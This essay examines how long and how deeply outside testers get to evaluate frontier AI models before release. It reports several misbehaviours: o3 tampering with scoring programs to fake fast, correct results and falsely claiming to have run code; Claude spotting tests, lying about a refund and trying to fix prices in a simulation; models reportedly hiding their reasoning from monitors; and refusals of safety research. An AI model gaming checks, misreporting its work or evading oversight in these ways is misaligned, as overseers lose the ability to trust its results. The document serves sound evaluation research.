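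OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI answered the complaint that outsiders were testing unfinished checkpoints by saying that these were nearly identical to the final models. It also pointed out that no common standard requires fine-tuning tests, and said it followed best practice and documented what it did.

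Automation saves time in some stages of testing, such as sending thousands of prompts, which a computer can do overnight. It saves less time when a tester has to work out why a model failed a task, or when the developer has to repair a safeguard.

The eight people probably described their own experience accurately, even though METR's work on o3 lasted more than a few days. METR tested earlier checkpoints, and anyone who had to wait for the final version would have had less time.

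The comparison with GPT-4 also exaggerates the change for outsiders. The six months covered OpenAI's whole testing process, in which each outside expert worked the equivalent of about one to five full-time days. Together they spent at most about 2,000 hours on GPT-4, less than half the outside hours OpenAI later reported for GPT-5. But GPT-4's testers had months to come back with a new idea or try a newer version, and hiring more people for a week can't make up for that.

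### Have the windows kept shrinking?

In the public figures, testers' time with models has gone up and down rather than steadily declining. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week for o1-preview and GPT-4.5 to three weeks for o3 and GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 and 19 with GPT-6.2 Astra, though the 19 days include the wait for updated versions. The British institute's time with Anthropic's models rose slightly from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, then dropped sharply for Opus 4.6.

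Testing time does seem to have dropped sharply before most of these tests took place. GPT-4o's red teamers began work in early March 2024, about two and a half months before the launch, and continued until late June. Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. But GPT-4o was tested by a large group of recruited red teamers, so the time they had isn't directly comparable with METR's six days on o1-preview.

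Developers now release models more often, which makes the trend harder to judge. Between September 2024 and November 2025, METR spent about ten weeks in total on the five OpenAI releases in the table. Those separate windows let METR follow OpenAI's progress more closely than a single long one would have. They were less suitable for developing a new kind of test, because each ended before METR could do much more than run and adjust its existing tests. After six days with o1-preview, METR could not confidently say how capable the model might be.

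### The case for 20 business days

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls a period of at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods." The Code binds only the companies that sign it, and the word "most" leaves room for shorter tests even at those companies. Charnock and colleagues describe the 20 days as a requirement in one passage and as appropriate in another, and the second description is closer to the Code's wording. They also complain that the Code demands "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without saying what that means in practice.

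AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, gives a similar figure but under a narrower condition. It states that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for all the stages of an evaluation when the system is "substantially novel". AEF-1 is a professional standard rather than a law, and SecureBio says it aims to follow it.

The condition about novelty is sensible, since a minor update shouldn't need a month of new tests. But it is hard to apply in advance, because testing is partly how people find out whether a model is new in any important way. SecureBio concluded only after testing GPT-6.2 Astra that the model was not a distinct step up in biological ability.

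METR's access to GPT-5 is the only window in the table that might have met the 20-day figure. It had 20 weekdays from July 10 to August 6, the day before the release, if it kept its access to the end, which it may not have done, and it handed over preliminary results on August 1. SecureBio had 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra before its final report was due. An applicant to OpenAI's 2024 open call would have needed access to o3-mini by January 3 to get 20 weekdays before the launch, but applications didn't close until January 10.

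Charnock and colleagues make the most detailed argument for longer windows. They write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, using basic prompts, public tests and existing tools. They usually can't design new methods, build software for a particular model or repeat tests that went wrong. More time lets evaluators do all three and makes them more likely to find a hidden ability. It can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a worrying test before reporting it.

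This convincingly describes how the work is done, but it doesn't establish that 20 days is the right number. Nobody seems to have given two similar teams different amounts of time with the same model and compared what they found. Charnock and colleagues also assume that staffing stays the same, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. A small volunteer team with teaching to do might get much less out of four weeks than METR would.

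### What longer windows cost

A developer that gives testers more time has to assign employees to supervise them for longer, and it may have to delay a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5. Twenty business days of testing take 28 calendar days, more than a third of either gap. A company that waited until its model was finished to start outside testing would fall well behind a rival that didn't wait.

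A developer could let testers start earlier by giving them a checkpoint of the unfinished model, but some results may be out of date by launch. The usual compromise is to test an early version at length and check the final one briefly, which works only if the developer leaves enough time for the final check.

A developer that can't give evaluators four weeks could make a shorter window more productive. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators see log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Evaluators would then need fewer attempts to estimate how often the model would give a dangerous answer. They also suggest sharing more information about the model, though they admit that evaluators with only a few days may not have time to read it.

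Testers aren't in a strong position to insist on more time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side." Chan attributes short windows, limited access and expensive tests to that dependence.

Some questions can't be answered by testing for longer. METR worries that a model might learn during training to hide bad behavior from its developer's monitoring. It writes that an ordinary pre-release test can't rule this out, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of outside assurance for similar reasons. The lowest is a fixed-length audit, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditors.

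Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training because a model could do harm inside the company. This is a good reason to start earlier, but the weeks before launch still matter. Criminals outside the company generally can't use a model until its release, and the safeguards meant to stop them are often among the last parts finished.

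## Can a short testing window produce serious findings?

A short testing window can reveal specific, serious faults in a model. With only days or weeks of access, outside testers have caught one unreleased model cheating on its tests and found that another had lost a defense against misuse. A short window is much less useful for showing that a model is safe, because testers have to cover many situations, including some they haven't thought of yet, and a rare fault may never appear in the time they have.

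### What testers had to leave undone

Critics of short windows often cite METR's work on o3. METR warned that it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected o3 to score higher with more elicitation.

METR had estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. If METR was right about elicitation, the true figure was higher, though nobody knows by how much. Developers use results like this to decide which safeguards a model needs, so an underestimate can leave a model with too few. After release, users have months to discover methods that testers didn't have time to try.

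Apollo Research had a different problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which it declined to assess formally. According to a summary that Apollo helped write for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Apollo saw no egregious misbehavior in preliminary tests, but Claude often remarked that it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only for that reason, so Apollo thought it could learn little from the results about how Claude would act elsewhere. The summary warns against treating the testing as evidence either way.

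This was honest, but it left the public without Apollo's judgment on an important model. A few more weeks might not have been enough, because Apollo first had to work out how to test a model that can detect when it's being tested.

The main evidence that some faults take months to surface comes from GPT-4. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* repeats a claim that testers found dangerous capabilities two months into a review that lasted up to six months. The claim comes from an anonymous source in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). A three-week review run in the same way would have ended before testers found those capabilities.

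However, testers may work for only part of a two-month window. GPT-4's outside experts each worked the equivalent of a few days. The source didn't specify which capabilities were found or when anyone began looking for them, so a team that already had the right test might have found them in the first week.

### What testers found anyway

Before o3 was released, the research lab Transluce found that the model often told users it had run code, although the version tested had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, o3 claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. When users challenged these claims, it tended to make up more to defend them. Transluce published its report on the day of the release, but it is unclear how long the lab had access to the model.

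A short testing window is long enough to prove some faults. For example, a model without a code tool cannot run code, so a single transcript in which it claims to have done so is enough to show that the claim is false.

METR gives a model a programming task, then runs a scoring program on what the model produces. During its two to three weeks with o3, METR noticed that the model sometimes tampered with the scoring instead of doing the task, a form of cheating known as reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports rates of this behavior as well as examples. In one example, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip. The scoring program had already worked out the correct answer to check o3's against. o3 wrote code that found this stored answer and returned it, and that also stopped the timer from waiting for the chip to finish, so the result looked correct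 and almost instantaneous.

OpenAI reported that o3 cheated in roughly 1% of all attempts, while The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* gave METR's figure as 1–2%. Both figures are averages, and the rate varied enormously between tasks.

| Attempts counted | Share in which o3 cheated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All of METR's tasks | Roughly 1%, or 1–2% | OpenAI; The Decoder |
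| HCAST, METR's broad set of tasks | 0.7% | METR |
| RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks | About 30%, calculated from METR's statement that the rate was more than 43 times higher than on HCAST | METR |
| The RE-Bench task of speeding up a graphics chip operation | 21% (5 of 24), counting only successful cheating | OpenAI |
| The RE-Bench task with the most cheating | 100% | METR |

METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench partly because it could read the whole scoring program there, which made the program easier to attack and may have prompted o3 to try. The tasks were also harder. OpenAI had recommended RE-Bench to applicants in December 2024 as an example of good work, so a volunteer who ran it on an early copy of o3 might have found the cheating too.

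After the release, METR ran more experiments, which it described in June 2025. It asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans was what the user wanted, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR also added different instructions to a task, with 20 runs for each. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of the 20 runs. The pre-release work had shown that o3 cheated, and these later experiments showed that it often did so while recognizing that users would object.

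METR considered the cheating fairly harmless in itself, because o3 described what it was doing and its code usually failed in obvious ways. METR was more worried about what the model had learned in training. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes how a software engineer with little research experience later repeated part of the work, which suggests that people outside specialist organizations can reproduce a well-documented finding.

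The fastest repair came after SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in fall 2026. Companies that make custom DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. One of SecureBio's benchmarks measures whether an AI agent can help someone get around this screening. OpenAI's models normally have two defenses against requests for such help: the model should refuse, and separate biology classifiers should block the request.

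SecureBio received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one with the biology classifiers switched off. That version refused only 2.1% of the benchmark's requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them with their classifiers off. Sometimes GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio points out that a user might apply the same advice to the dangerous sequence.

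SecureBio reported the missing refusals within its first week. A week later, 11 days before the release, OpenAI supplied a new version that had no classifiers and refused every request on the benchmark.

Ordinary users were probably never close to getting this help, because the classifiers blocked every request in the versions set up for the public. The fault was a missing second defense, which would have mattered if someone had bypassed the classifiers or if OpenAI had turned them off for a trusted customer who then misused the model. The model could give useful help, since it scored 69.8% on the benchmark with both defenses removed, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

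SecureBio could work this quickly because it already had the benchmark and knew how earlier models had behaved. A drop in refusals from 100% to 2% is also so large that a few dozen requests would have revealed it. Judging how well the repair works is harder, since a model could learn to refuse requests that resemble the benchmark's and still answer others.

Finding a problem early doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed before release, though. METR saw similar cheating in the public version of o3. OpenAI may have found it easier to get o3 to refuse requests on one narrow topic again than to remove a habit it probably learned across much of its training. METR also warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can teach it to cheat less visibly.

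Sometimes testers find a fault while looking for something else. Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 4.6 through Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which the model manages a vending machine business, to see how much money it could make. Claude promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then considered how to avoid paying it. It also tried to fix prices with its competitors. Its instructions were to do what it took to maximize profits, so the result is weak evidence of how often Claude would lie in an ordinary job. But Anthropic took the behavior seriously enough to warn developers against giving the model such single-minded instructions.

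### One failure against a thousand successes

All of these findings are about faults that testers actually saw. Ruling out a fault is much harder, and a simple calculation shows why.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the model fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^1000. When *p* is 0.3%, that chance is about 5%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. For a reasonably large number of trials *n* with no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

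At a rate of 0.3%, the model could fail 3,000 times in a million requests of that kind. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. That might be feasible for short questions, which a computer can send automatically, but it would be very hard for a task that takes an AI agent several hours.

By the same calculation, a tester using HCAST, where o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs, would have needed about 430 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it cheat at least once. On RE-Bench, where it cheated in 30% of runs, nine would have been enough. The choice of benchmark could therefore have determined whether a tester found the cheating in an afternoon or missed it for the whole testing window.

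The trials also have to be independent. Someone who sends ten questions 100 times each has 1,000 results, but has learned about only ten questions. And the calculation assumes that the tester notices every failure. METR compared its two ways of detecting cheating by an earlier Claude model. Together they found five cases, of which an AI monitor caught four and a search for suspiciously high scores caught three. If a monitor catches only 80% of failures, the limit after 1,000 apparently clean runs rises from 0.3% to about 0.37%. The change is small, but five cases are too few to say how many failures METR's monitor misses.

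The most serious limitation is that the 0.3% applies only to situations like those in the test. A model that never fails in English may still fail in Farsi. It may also behave differently when it detects no signs of testing, and no number of ordinary test runs would rule that out.

Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and found no case of it. It also found that the model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. This comparison gave a clear result because the institute could test the models on the same tasks.

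The institute was much less confident about sabotage. It cautioned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident it wouldn't be caught. When the institute showed Claude two conversations and asked which one was a test, Claude was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet Claude mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of the institute's interactions. Apollo saw such remarks much more often, presumably because it used different tests. Anthropic found in its own work that Claude often recognized a test without mentioning it, so the low rate of remarks is weak evidence that Claude rarely noticed it was being tested.

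With more time, testers could invent a wider range of situations for this part of the work and make them more realistic. The critics are therefore right that a short window can't support strong claims that a model is safe, but it can still reveal serious problems.

### What deeper access can replace

A tester who can see more of a model may need less time to understand it. Researchers usually describe levels of access using terms defined in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, a tester can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of its inner workings, such as the probabilities behind each word. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights, which are the numbers set during training. A tester may also get "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer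 built the model and plans to use it.

Charnock and colleagues combine these ideas into three access levels, each covering the model, information about it and time:

- Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access with minimal information. The authors think it might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- Access Level 2 (AL2) is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones. Testers can train it further on their own data and see how its safety filters respond.
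- Access Level 3 (AL3) is white-box access with comprehensive information, including the developer's full internal test reports. It might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

Even AL1 includes model versions without safety training, the model's written reasoning, the ability to switch off filters, and at least 20 business days for testing. The only team known to have published from OpenAI's 2024 open call did not have comparable access.

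| | AL1 | Open-call team, o3-mini | METR, o3 | SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model | Several, including one without safety training | A beta version | Earlier checkpoints | Several, including one without biological safeguards |
| Filters | Testers can switch them off | On | Not stated | Off in some versions |
| Written reasoning | Yes | None reported | A sample of 25, through a pilot project | Not stated |
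| Inside information | Basic facts about training, safeguards and internal tests | None reported | Some internal test results, with help interpreting them | Suggestions for elicitation |
| Time | At least 20 business days | 9 days of test runs | 15 days, or three weeks | 18 days from first access (October 26) to final report (November 13) |

The filters made the biggest difference. The open-call team couldn't see how o3-mini would have responded to the prompts that OpenAI's API blocked. If SecureBio had tested GPT-6.2 Astra through similar filters, it would have seen the classifiers block every request on its DNA benchmark. It would probably have reported a perfect score and missed the fault, and an extra month of testing the public version might not have changed that.

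Access to a model's reasoning can save time too. A low score may mean that a model can't do a task, or that it is deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A tester who sees only the answers might need many experiments to tell which. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

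OpenAI can share some of a model's hidden reasoning, which METR can't normally see, while keeping most of it secret. In the pilot project on o3, METR wrote instructions for an AI classifier that looked for signs of cheating. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries, including o3's hidden reasoning, and gave METR the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 others chosen at random. METR read these and confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about cheating.

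Information from a model's developer helps testers judge how far to trust their own results. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of METR's questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. A volunteer with an API key doesn't have that reassurance, so if a model does badly on their test, they may not know whether it lacks the ability or they set it up wrong.

Testers can measure rare answers with far fewer attempts if they can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible words. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous one-word answer an average of once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who could only read the answers would need about 30,000 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once, while one who could see the probabilities could get the figure from a single attempt. This works only if the tester knows which answer to look for, so it's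 more useful for measuring a known danger than for discovering a new one.

Charnock and colleagues think that richer information or deeper access could partly offset a short testing window, but not truly substitute for time, because testers usually need more time to make use of more access. They also note that some faults, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, are very hard to find from outside, even with full information about the training data. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private.

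*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that developers could already offer AL2, using methods such as remote access that keeps the weights on the company's servers. It points out that in practice, outsiders often get only black-box access through an API, and even that is at the developer's discretion.

Models' written reasoning may also become less reliable. In the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reports that the most advanced unreleased models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Mills relies on unnamed sources, but METR had warned in 2025 that careless training could cause this behavior. If the behavior becomes common, testers will need more time to check whether a model's reasoning matches what it does.

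### When the model changes before launch

Another objection to early testing is that the public may get a different model. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions, The Decoder reported.

The evidence from these tests partly supports OpenAI. METR got its 0.7% figure from an earlier version of o3 and saw similar results in the released one. The British institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 and later found that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. Both organizations were measuring tendencies that come from a model's general training, and a developer is unlikely to change those tendencies much in the last few weeks before release.

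Safeguards can change much faster. SecureBio saw the refusal rate on its DNA benchmark rise from 2.1% to 100% within two weeks. That was an improvement, but a late change could also remove a refusal, which would make an earlier good test result misleading.

Anthropic found that abilities can also vary between versions. Some snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 did better on tests related to weapons, and others on hacking or working independently. For its final assessment, Anthropic used the highest score any snapshot achieved. This is a sensible precaution for estimating how dangerous a model might be, though it wouldn't help with a missing safeguard.

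Faults are also much easier to recheck than clean results. A tester with 20 prompts that made an early version misbehave can run them on the final version in minutes, but one who found nothing after thousands of varied trials would have to repeat most of the work to be equally confident about the new version. So changes to a model before release are a weaker objection to short testing windows when the goal is to find faults than when it is to show that the model is safe.

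### Models already at work

The most important objection for the future is that any test just before release comes too late. In December 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about o3 partly because OpenAI had trained it on computers connected to the internet and to people. He thought it no longer seemed safe "to train first and conduct evals only before user releases."

Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the complaint in *o3 oh my*, thought training o3 this way had probably been safe. He put the chance above 90% and considered 99% a reasonable claim, but not 99.9%. He worried that developers would keep the same habits until they trained a model for which those habits were dangerous. He still saw malicious users as the main threat from o3, and testing before release can help with that.

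According to OpenAI's summary of METR's work on o3, testing a model's abilities after training lets outsiders give only limited assurances about its safety, and stronger assurances might require tests during development and tests for sandbagging. METR also stated publicly that pre-deployment testing of abilities was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself."

By late 2026, this concern was immediate. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed those models could be released safely. Unreleased models had already caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies,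 while others wanted to stop training new ones.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to do more work on security. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Both spokespeople accepted that risk can begin before launch, but neither offered outside researchers a way to check what is happening.

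A longer testing window wouldn't solve this problem if it still opened only when a model was nearly ready for release. If a company never releases its strongest model, the window might not open at all. SecureBio's method would work just as well on a model that only employees use, but the company would have to give SecureBio access with no launch planned.

Still, tests on models awaiting release can reveal something about models that developers keep internal. METR has seen cheating in o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it believes the cause is a training method that several developers use. A company that learns of such a fault in one model has good reason to look for it in the stronger model it is training next. The fault may be harder to spot there, because a more capable model might not describe its cheating openly, as o3 did.
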